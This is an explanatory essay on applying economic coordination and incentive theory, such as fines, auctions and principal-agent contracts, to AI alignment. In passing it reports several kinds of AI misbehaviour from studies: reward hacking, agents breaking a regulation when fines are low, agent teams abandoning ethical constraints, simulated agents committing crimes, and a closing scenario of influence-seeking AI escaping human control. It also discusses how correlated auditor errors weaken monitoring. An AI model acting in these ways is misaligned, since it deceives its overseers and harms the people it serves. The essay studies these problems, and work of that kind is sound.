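# Whether solutions to human coordination problems carry over to AI alignment, and back

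## Coordination problems, AI alignment, and three meanings of transfer

In a coordination problem, individuals acting separately reach a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Fishing boats empty a fishery when each takes a little too much, and neighbours go without a drain they all want when each waits for someone else to pay. People have built contracts, courts, votes, auctions, audits and rules for shared resources to deal with such problems, and economists have studied these remedies for decades. AI alignment is a younger field that aims to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Parts of it look familiar to an economist, because someone gives the system a task without being able to see everything it knows or does. Companies now deploy AI agents (AI systems, usually built around a language model, that take actions over several steps),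 and these agents increasingly deal with one another. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the remedies that work on people also work on AI systems, and whether what they learn from AI can help human institutions.

### Two caps and four outcomes

The best-known coordination problem is the prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version without prisoners. Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue. Both would rather have two caps than one, and one than none. Each decides separately whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. The table lists Bill's result first, then Rose's.

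| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping his cap and 2 by giving it away. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better either way. Rose is in the same position, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, though each would have had 2 if both had given. Neither can do better by switching alone, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium. A social dilemma is a coordination problem like this one, in which each participant gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

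Other coordination problems are easier to solve. In the stag hunt, using the payoffs from *The Stag Hunt*, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever they expect the other to hunt, so "all stag" and "all hare" are both stable, and the obstacle to hunting stag is a lack of trust. Game theorists often reserve the term "coordination game" for cases like this, but a coordination problem in the wider sense can also involve conflicting incentives, as the cap game does. A believable promise may be enough to solve a stag hunt, but a promise in the cap game changes nothing unless something enforces it.

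People do not always play as the theory predicts. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft, explained this partly by saying that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

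### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Delegation creates its own conflict, which economists call the principal-agent problem. A manager (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) for a project. The manager can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. Suppose effort raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% and costs the worker the equivalent of $20. A flat wage gives the worker no reason to make the effort. A bonus of *b* dollars for success makes it worthwhile if 0.8*b* − 20 is at least 0.4*b*, so the bonus must be at least $50.

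With a $50 bonus, the worker can expect to earn $40 on average for effort that costs only $20. A manager who could watch the work would need to pay only $20, assuming the worker has no better offer elsewhere and the manager cannot fine the worker for failure. The other $20 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to hire it because the principal cannot see everything it knows or does.

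Real contracts also have to account for luck. The Nobel Prize organisation's *Popular information* (2016), on the work of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains that the harder it is to observe effort, the less pay should depend on measured performance, since the worker would otherwise carry too much risk. In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom added that most jobs consist of several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers may neglect creativity and independent thinking, which matter as much but are harder to score. A fixed salary can then be better than a bonus. This is probably the closest result in the older literature to the trouble AI developers have with reward.

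### Choosing the rules

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. The rules, called a mechanism, determine outcomes, rewards or penalties based on what participants report or do. This is difficult because participants know things the designer does not, such as what an item is worth to them, and need not be honest about them.

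*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) opens with the standard success story, the second-price auction. Two buyers each submit one sealed bid. If the winner pays the winning bid, both have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, a buyer who values the item at $100 does best to bid $100, whatever the rival does. Bidding $120 would change the result only if the rival bid between $100 and $120, and the buyer would then overpay. Bidding $80 would change it only if the rival bid between $80 and $100, and the buyer would then miss a bargain.

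A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest and obedient behaviour is each participant's best choice. The second-price auction meets a stricter standard and is strategy-proof, meaning that truthful reporting is best whatever the other participants do. (Leonid Hurwicz, who introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, had the stricter standard in mind. Later economists loosened it, so that honesty need only be best when the others are honest too.)

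The central theorem of the field is the revelation principle: a mechanism that asks for honest reports can achieve anything that any other mechanism can. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, includes a short proof, roughly as follows. The proof starts with any mechanism, however complicated, in which every participant has found their best way to play. It then adds a clerk, who asks each participant for their private information and plays the original game for them exactly as they would have. Lying to the clerk amounts to playing the original game as somebody with different information would, which every participant could have done before and had no reason to do. So honesty is the best choice, and the outcome is the same as before.

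The principle is useful mainly for finding out what no rule can do, because a researcher needs to search only the institutions in which people report their private information and do best by reporting it honestly. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), also from the Academy, illustrates this with a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Each knows only their own value for it, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. They name prices at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two. Erika has a reason to name a price above her true value, and Peter has a reason to name one below his. In the best equilibrium with simple bidding strategies, they trade only if the piano is worth at least 1/4 more to Peter than to Erika, so some worthwhile trades never happen. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism that leaves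 both free to walk away can make all worthwhile trades happen, and that none can do better on average than this auction's best equilibrium.

Two qualifications will matter for AI. First, the clerk reproduces one equilibrium of the original mechanism, but the new mechanism may have other, worse equilibria. Second, the proof above covers only hidden information. Myerson extended the principle to hidden actions, where participants must find it best both to report honestly and to follow the mechanism's instructions.

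### What training does to a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers make a language model. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

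Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and much of it relies on reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, a program compares the model's output with the known solution and returns a score. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes this score as *r* = *V*(*o*, *a*), where *o* is the output, *a* the correct answer and *V* the checking program, and training maximises the average of *r*. No such program exists for helpfulness or tact. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes how developers instead get the score from a separate reward model, trained on people's judgments of pairs of answers.

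A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the model's weights, so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The word misleadingly suggests a wage, but the model receives nothing it can spend. What the model comes to want, if "want" is the right word, is a separate question. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats the preferences that emerge from pretraining and post-training as unknown to the designer.

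A reward can also miss what its designers meant. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it earned. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this case to compare a reward to a contract that leaves things out, and they regard such gaps as largely unavoidable. This behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task.

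Language models do similar things in everyday work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a data-entry job with an item missing, where the model fails if it makes up the entry instead of reporting the gap. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that even without training on the particular task, frontier models scored high on the reward they could observe and did worse on safety objectives that the testers kept hidden. Some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

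### One loyal system and many loyal systems

So far the question has been whether one system serves its principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls this "single-single" alignment, between one AI agent and one person, and argues that it is too narrow a goal. A separate question is whether many systems together produce an acceptable result. The cap game shows that agents can each serve their principals and still produce a poor result together. If Bill and Rose each had a perfectly loyal and competent AI agent, Bill's would keep the blue cap, Rose's would keep the red one, and both owners would be stuck with 1. Better single-single alignment would not help them, because their agents would already be doing exactly what Bill and Rose would have done themselves.

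An auction can produce a good result even when the bidders care nothing for the seller. Much of the appeal of mechanism design for AI is that it might similarly let a designer get acceptable results from systems whose goals nobody has been able to determine.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents may fail to cooperate when they share a goal (miscoordination) or when their goals differ (conflict). In a market, where the public wants sellers to compete, the failure is cooperation between them (collusion). A measure that helps with one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a private channel between agents might fix miscoordination but make collusion easy.

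There is some evidence that agents behave less ethically in teams even when they share a goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single models and to teams of agents running on the same model. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the single model scored 2.92 points higher than the team on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every case in which a model had refused the task. Team members worked on narrow pieces of a task and dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole task. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

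How much this proves depends on what "aligned" means. Shen and colleagues measured adherence to the behaviour standard that Anthropic publishes for its models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that studies in this area use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiment is good evidence that testing one model is not enough to establish how a team will behave, but it doesn't show whether a team of perfectly aligned agents would fail in the same way.

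### What it would mean for a solution to transfer

The claim that a solution "transfers" from human institutions to AI can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

Transfer may mean that a theorem still holds for AI systems. Checking this requires going through the proof to see whether each premise fairly describes them. Sometimes a premise needs changing. In the textbook revelation principle, for example, any participant can pretend to be any other type. An AI system can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks, and Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the principle under that restriction.

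They may mean that a rule still works in practice, which has to be tested on the systems in question. A valid theorem doesn't guarantee this for people or machines. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the second-price auction's guarantee rests on strong assumptions and that human decisions can depart far from rational models. Language models may depart from them in other ways. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report that these models can behave like textbook economic agents in choices about risk and time, but warn that the way developers build them can make their behavior diverge from economic theory.

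Or they may mean that progress on one problem helps to solve the other. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the strong claim that the core problem of delegating to AI agents is structurally equivalent to the one economists have studied, and that AI researchers should therefore use the tools of social science. A shared structure is a good reason to look for such progress, but showing that it has transferred requires an example of an alignment problem that became easier. Progress in AI can also help human institutions. Tacchetti and colleagues, for example, review neural networks that design auctions, taxes and redistribution schemes for people.

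A mechanism can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes cake-cutting as a small model of alignment. Two AI agents each try to get as much cake as possible, while their user wants an even split. One agent cuts and the other chooses first, so the cutter expects to be left with the smaller piece and cuts evenly. As a theorem this carries over easily, because the proof only needs a cutter who wants more cake, can cut accurately and expects the other agent to take the bigger piece, whether or not either agent is human. In practice the rule might still fail. A chat model made agreeable by training could cut one large piece and one small one and let the other agent have the large one, without breaking the rule. Even if the rule worked every time, it would do little for alignment research,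 because whoever chose it had to know beforehand that both agents wanted cake, and finding out what a real AI system wants is a large part of the problem.

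## Listing what a mechanism assumes before applying it to AI

The cake-cutting rule was easy to carry over as a theorem because its conditions fit into one sentence. Most mechanisms have more conditions, and economists leave many of them unstated because people nearly always meet them. For example, people who write about fines don't mention the assumption that the offender will still exist next week. The first step in applying a mechanism to AI is therefore to write it as "if these conditions hold, this behaviour follows", including the conditions that seem obvious, and then to check whether AI systems meet each one.

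Fines make a convenient example. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. In the simplest version, offenders keep what they gain even if somebody catches them, and a fine deters if

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain. Suppose the gain is 10 and the probability of detection is 0.2. A penalty of 60 costs the offender 12 on average, so it deters. A penalty of 40 costs only 8, so it doesn't. The break-even penalty is 50.

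Becker thought that offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else and differ in their benefits and costs. The rule therefore needs no judgment of an offender's character, but it does rely on at least five conditions:

- **Stable preferences.** The agent weighs the gain and the penalty on one scale, which stays the same from one occasion to the next.
- **Lasting identity.** The agent that offends is still there when the penalty arrives.
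- **Independent errors.** If several checkers look for offences, they don't all miss the same ones.
- **Penalties that matter.** The agent changes what it does in order to avoid *F*.
- **Enforcement.** Somebody really does check at the rate *p*, and imposes *F* on offenders and not on others.

Whoever sets a fine must also know *g*, which is hard when a principal doesn't know what its agent can do. Other mechanisms depend on different assumptions. A vote, for example, needs voters' errors to be independent but doesn't need penalties.

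### Gain, detection and penalty for a model

The three quantities mean different things while a developer is training a model and after people have started to use it.

| | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Extra reward for an output that breaks the rule | Whatever breaking the rule brings, such as a finished task or money saved for the user |
| Detection | Share of rule-breaking outputs that the grader flags | Chance that a monitor, a user or another agent notices |
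| Penalty | Reward that the grader subtracts | A lost score, credit or permission, which the model usually knows about only from text |

We can apply Becker's arithmetic to training without assuming anything about what the model wants. With a penalty of 60, outputs that break the rule earn 2 less on average than outputs that keep it, so training makes them rarer. With a penalty of 40, they earn 2 more, so training makes them more common. If the grader also withholds the gain of 10 from the outputs it catches, the break-even penalty falls from 50 to 40. Researchers have built on this idea by training a solver model against an auditor model.

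But the average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose the grader flags 40% of violations in one kind of task and none in another, and the two kinds are equally common. Detection still averages 20%, so a penalty of 60 looks sufficient. But the expected penalty for breaking the rule is 24 in the first kind of task and zero in the second, so training can teach the model to break the rule only in the second. Violations that cluster where checking is weakest are a sign that this has happened.

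A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so a penalty works only if the model takes it into account when producing its next action. Most of the difficulties below come from this.

### Stable preferences

Becker's rule compares a certain gain with a gamble, so it needs consistent preferences that extend to gambles. The best-known evidence that language models have such preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper had 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as Becker's arithmetic requires.

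Those choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. On question-answering tasks, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of 13.

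A low rate of cycles also doesn't prove that a model has a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the repeated choices of seven open models on four topics. It failed to do so in nearly every case, even when they held the wording and order of the options fixed. In one moral dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. This is probably not the whole explanation, because their method found only a single ranking for eight of the 28 combinations of model and topic. The models they tested were also fairly small, so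 the largest models may well be more consistent.

Deterrence would work differently on a model whose preferences switch between conversations. Suppose a penalty counts as 60 for the model in 70% of conversations and as 30 in the rest. Its average weight is 51, so with a detection probability of 0.2 the expected penalty is 10.2. If the gain from offending is slightly less than that, a designer who looked only at the average would expect no offences, but the model would offend in the 30% of conversations where the expected penalty is only 6. As the penalty rises, a model with one stable ranking should go from offending to complying near the break-even point, whereas a model that switches would offend in some conversations and comply in others over a range of penalties.

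Other checks take less work. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model's architecture does not guarantee stable preferences, so they have to be tested. One of their conditions is that a model should be equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same option. According to Wang and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster also found that all the models they tested avoided risk, but to very different degrees. A penalty somewhat below 50 might therefore deter one model and not another. Preferences may also change with the prompt, which is a further problem.

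### Lasting identity

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, which AI agents may not have. Operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, which makes sanctions harder to enforce. In the running example, suppose a third of the offending agents are gone before a penalty of 60 reaches them. The expected penalty then falls from 12 to 8, which is too low to deter offences. One would expect more offences shortly before a planned reset, or worse behaviour from new accounts than from old ones.

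When a mechanism assumes a lasting agent, it helps to specify what lasts. The agent might be the model's weights, a running copy with its own memory, an account on a platform, or the company that operates it. Fining an account does not change the weights. Retraining the weights changes every later copy, including copies of agents that did nothing wrong. Identity is less of a problem in training, because the update changes the same weights that produced the output.

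Törnberg's remedy is to hold identifiable people or organisations responsible, and to keep records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, which holds their operators accountable in this way. I think of this as once again applying Becker's rule to the kind of party it was written for.

The operator has money to lose and will still exist next month, so a fine can affect it, but the fine deters the agent's behaviour only if the operator can control that behaviour. Törnberg offers an argument without an experiment and regards how agents respond to such rules as an open empirical question.

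### Independent errors

When detection depends on more than one checker, *p* in Becker's rule depends on whether the checkers err independently. Suppose the penalty is 40 and an AI auditor catches 20% of offences, so the expected penalty is 8, which is too low to deter them. A second auditor that also catches 20% raises detection to 36% if the two err independently (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), and the expected penalty rises to 14.4. If the second auditor misses exactly the offences the first one misses, detection stays at 20% and the expected penalty stays at 8.

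Copies of one model are closer to the second case. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation *ρ* between the errors of two copies was about 0.70. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

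The correlation between copies was 0.70, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies can't raise that above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Accuracy stayed flat from five copies to 40. The correlation between different small models was 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

If auditors' errors were as correlated as errors on the quiz, two copies of one model would together catch 24.8% of offences, making the expected penalty 9.9, just too low to deter. Two different models would catch 29.6%, raising the expected penalty to 11.8, which is enough. These figures are only illustrative, because auditing is a different task and the quiz focused on common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations.

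Mixing models from different companies may help less than these numbers suggest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. However, it measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and on that measure two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether agreement counts as "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by checking whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Begin and colleagues note that its survey of more than 350 models found widespread correlated errors.

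The cause of the agreement hardly matters for an audit, because an offence that every auditor misses goes unpunished even if they missed it because it was hard to spot. A designer can plant known offences and count how many get past all the auditors. In the example, 64% of offences would get past two independent auditors, and a much higher figure means that the second auditor adds little.

### Penalties that matter

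A model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models, and their fitted rankings predicted 94% of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to improve.

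This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to infer a model's preferences from its choices and use them as incentives. The result is weaker evidence about penalties, because the promised outcomes were hypothetical and the test measured quality of work, not obedience to a rule.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested Becker's rule more directly. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule would save the company $2,400. The study varied the fine and whether an audit was described as unlikely, possible or likely.

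When the regulation was a plain command with no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding a $2,400 fine and an "unlikely" audit cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. With a $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit, its compliance returned to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with or without the $2,400 fine.

Becker's rule fits Gemini's response to the two fines, but it cannot explain why Gemini complied when there was no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickup led more parents to come late, apparently because they saw it as a price. But the prompt that introduced the small fine also told the models that audits were unlikely, so the hint of weak enforcement may partly explain the result. The fine also fell on the company, so the experiment shows that some models do Becker's calculation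 on behalf of the firm they serve, not that a penalty on the models themselves would deter them.

A simple way to test whether a penalty matters to a model is to change the penalty and hold everything else fixed. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the penalty probably doesn't matter to it. If compliance falls when the penalty rises from zero, something other than deterrence was making the model comply, and the penalty may have displaced it.

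### Enforcement

Solving Becker's rule for *p* shows that the probability of detection must exceed *g*/*F*, which is one in six for a penalty of 60 and one in four for a penalty of 40. Raising the penalty lowers the detection rate required, but in the model of *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), severe penalties deter only if the principal is committed to monitoring. If a developer sets the penalty at 60 and then lets detection slip to 15%, the expected penalty is 9, which is below the gain of 10.

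*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents, all running on one Grok model. An agent that committed a crime of intimidation gained 80 points of influence, but lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points when a signed record made proof certain and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. Both penalties were smaller than the 80-point gain, so offenders still came out ahead on average.

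Sanctioned agents typically offended again within an hour of game time. Becker's rule predicts this, since the expected penalty was below the gain, so the result doesn't show that sanctions fail on AI agents. In addition, one agent, whose profile told it to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes. It treated a report as more conflict in its reasoning, so the sanction was hardly a penalty for it. In an earlier round, switching off the effects of influence made no clear difference to crime, which suggests that the gain in the formula didn't drive the crime.

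Enforcers can also be dishonest. In another of their experiments, the organisation that ran the platform let through 71 crimes by its own agent and upheld all 55 of that agent's false reports against innocent agents. Because *p* was zero for the favoured agent, no penalty could deter it. False convictions weaken deterrence for everyone else, because deterrence depends on how much more likely the guilty are to be punished than the innocent. If those risks are 20% and 5%, and the penalty is 60, offending raises the expected penalty by only 9.

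When the designer can specify the forbidden action exactly, blocking it may be better than punishing it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded no crimes in the runs where the software refused every criminal action, whatever the agents preferred. They were testing their own system, although they registered their plans in advance. Blocking can't prevent harms that a program doesn't detect, such as a misleading message.

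### What AI makes easier

Some features of AI make transfer easier than it would be between two human institutions. For example, a developer pays nothing for the rewards it gives in training. The manager in the earlier example had to pay a $50 bonus, and Becker had to count the cost of police, courts and prisons. A developer can change a penalty from 60 to 600 by editing a number, though checking outputs still costs money. Very large penalties are risky if the grader makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, a penalty of 600 lowers the average reward for an honest attempt by 30, and a model that is allowed to decline the task may learn to do so.

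Another advantage of AI agents is that they can be copied exactly. Human societies with different laws also differ in their people and history, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a law. Törnberg proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules. A researcher could give the same model the same tasks with penalties of 40 and 60, and see whether its behaviour changes. But one run of each is not enough, because results can vary under identical rules. In five runs with the same rules, Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted 93 blocked attempts at crime in one run and between 4 and 14 in each of the others.

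Software can also log every action, which makes offences easier to prove. In the simulated town, signed records proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Models also often leave evidence in their explanations. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96% of violations came with a mention of the regulation. Logging affects *p* only if somebody uses the logs. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues had the agents sign every action but enforced nothing, crime stayed about the same as without signatures.

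## Judging the analogy between hiring an agent and training an AI

Principal-agent theory is harder to check than Becker's rule, which has few enough conditions that a designer can check them one at a time. Economists have written many thousands of papers on the theory, under many different assumptions, and people who apply this work to AI often rely on a general resemblance between hiring a worker and training a model. Researchers have argued about that resemblance since at least 2018, and their argument is a useful guide to testing an analogy.

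### What a contract leaves out

An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means this seemingly complete agreement to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for much the same reasons.

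| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Designers can't either, so they fail to penalise some side effects |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | So do engineering and design |
| A court couldn't verify some of the facts | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some of the goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |

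The match is looser for gaps that people leave on purpose. A seller may keep quiet about a missing clause in order to profit from it later, whereas a model doesn't bargain over its reward. (A more advanced system might come close, by withholding information from designers who would otherwise change its reward.)

Their main point is that law and custom in effect fill gaps in a person's contract with terms that neither side wrote down. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around it. If she broke it, her employer could charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel bad.

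Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need similar outside support, along with AI systems that can work out what the norms around them require. They don't think designers could write the norms into the reward instead. For example, whether it is all right to break the vase may depend on whether the boxes hold supplies for injured patients, or whether the patients consider the vase sacred.

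A pay scheme that works in a firm relies partly on courts, reputations and consciences. An AI designer who copies only its written terms may get much worse results.

Language models have an advantage over the robot because their training text includes a great deal about how people treat vases. But a model that knows a norm may still break it if breaking it is rewarded. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade et al., 2025) extends the argument to these models. People judge answers in only a limited set of situations, and rewarding a model for helpfulness can teach it to write longer answers that are no more helpful.

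They also describe the model as accepting or rejecting a contract, with rejection meaning that training fails to produce the desired output. The analogy seems strained here. An employer must offer acceptable terms because a worker can refuse, but a model that fails to learn hasn't refused an offer, so there is no decision for better terms to change.

According to *Governing AI Agents*, American agency law, which governs people who act for others, fills gaps in an agent's instructions by expecting the agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares this implied authority to the task of an AI system with an imperfect objective. It also argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to two other concerns of agency law, loyalty and the treatment of third parties. Some duties are hard to carry over to AI. For example,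 a human agent must disclose important facts that they know or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows".

### Ten units of effort and two tasks

A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has what economists call a multitask problem. Suppose an agent divides ten units of effort between a task the principal can measure and one the principal can't. The value to the principal is the product of the two amounts of effort, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

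| Pay | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the measured task | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat pay, with an even split | 5 | 5 | 25 |

If the agent finds both tasks equally tiring, even a tiny bonus for the measured task leads the agent to put all their effort into it. A bigger bonus might make the agent work harder, but 14 units on one task and none on the other are still worth nothing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) prove a general version of this result, where a fixed wage is the best contract even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not whether the builder is courteous and attends to detail.

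The 25 depends on generous assumptions. The agent has to do ten units of work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom justify by assuming that people enjoy working up to a point. The agent must also be indifferent between the tasks, and so willing to divide the effort as the principal asks. The principal must know which division to ask for. An agent who slightly prefers the measured task might choose 8 and 2, worth 16. If the agent does nothing without a bonus, flat pay produces 0, which is no better than the bonus.

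How strongly the tasks compete matters too. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, and when both tasks should get some effort, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

*b* = *v*<sub>m</sub> − *d* × *v*<sub>u</sub>

where *v*<sub>m</sub> is what one more unit of measured work is worth to the principal, *v*<sub>u</sub> is the same for unmeasured work, and *d* is how many units of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. At the even split both values are 5 and *d* is 1, so the best bonus is zero. If the agent gave up only half a unit, the same values would justify a bonus of 2.5. If practice at one task made the other easier, *d* would be negative and the bonus should exceed 5.

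Flat pay for an agent corresponds to giving a model the same reward for every output. This training leaves the model roughly as it was, because it favours no output over another. Assuming an even split therefore means assuming that the model already attended to both tasks in about the right proportion before this training. This is plausible for a model that follows instructions well but false for an untrained network.

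Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes reward a measurable result less than they could. In a self-driving car, for example, a weaker reward for speed may let a less reliable reward for cooperative driving have more effect. AI researchers know the general danger as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but the multitask model adds a quantity to estimate, *d*. A developer could train copies of a model with different reward strengths on the measured task and pay people to grade a small sample of each copy's work on the other task. If the quality of that work doesn't fall as the reward grows, *d* is small and a strong reward is fairly safe.

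Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. This is easy with AI, since a developer can run two copies of a model. In the example, two agents with five units each would produce 25, and neither would have to be indifferent between the tasks, although the second must still work without a bonus. But splitting the job requires tasks that can be separated, and avoiding harm is usually part of how an agent does everything else. The teams that Shen and colleagues tested dropped ethical constraints when their members worked on narrow pieces.

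Another classic remedy is to sell the whole project to the agent, who then profits from choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that the equivalent for a robot would be to give it the true human objective. The theorem carries over, but a designer who could do that would already have solved the alignment problem. They more modestly suggest adding wider consequences to the reward, so that a photo-tagging system would also lose reward for bad publicity.

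### Whether smarter agents do more harm

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how AI might go wrong gradually. Machine learning is better suited to goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, than to goals like helping Bob work out whether he should. Companies would get better at raising profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would get better at reducing complaints while creating a false sense of security. AI systems that seek influence might also spread until people could no longer regain control.

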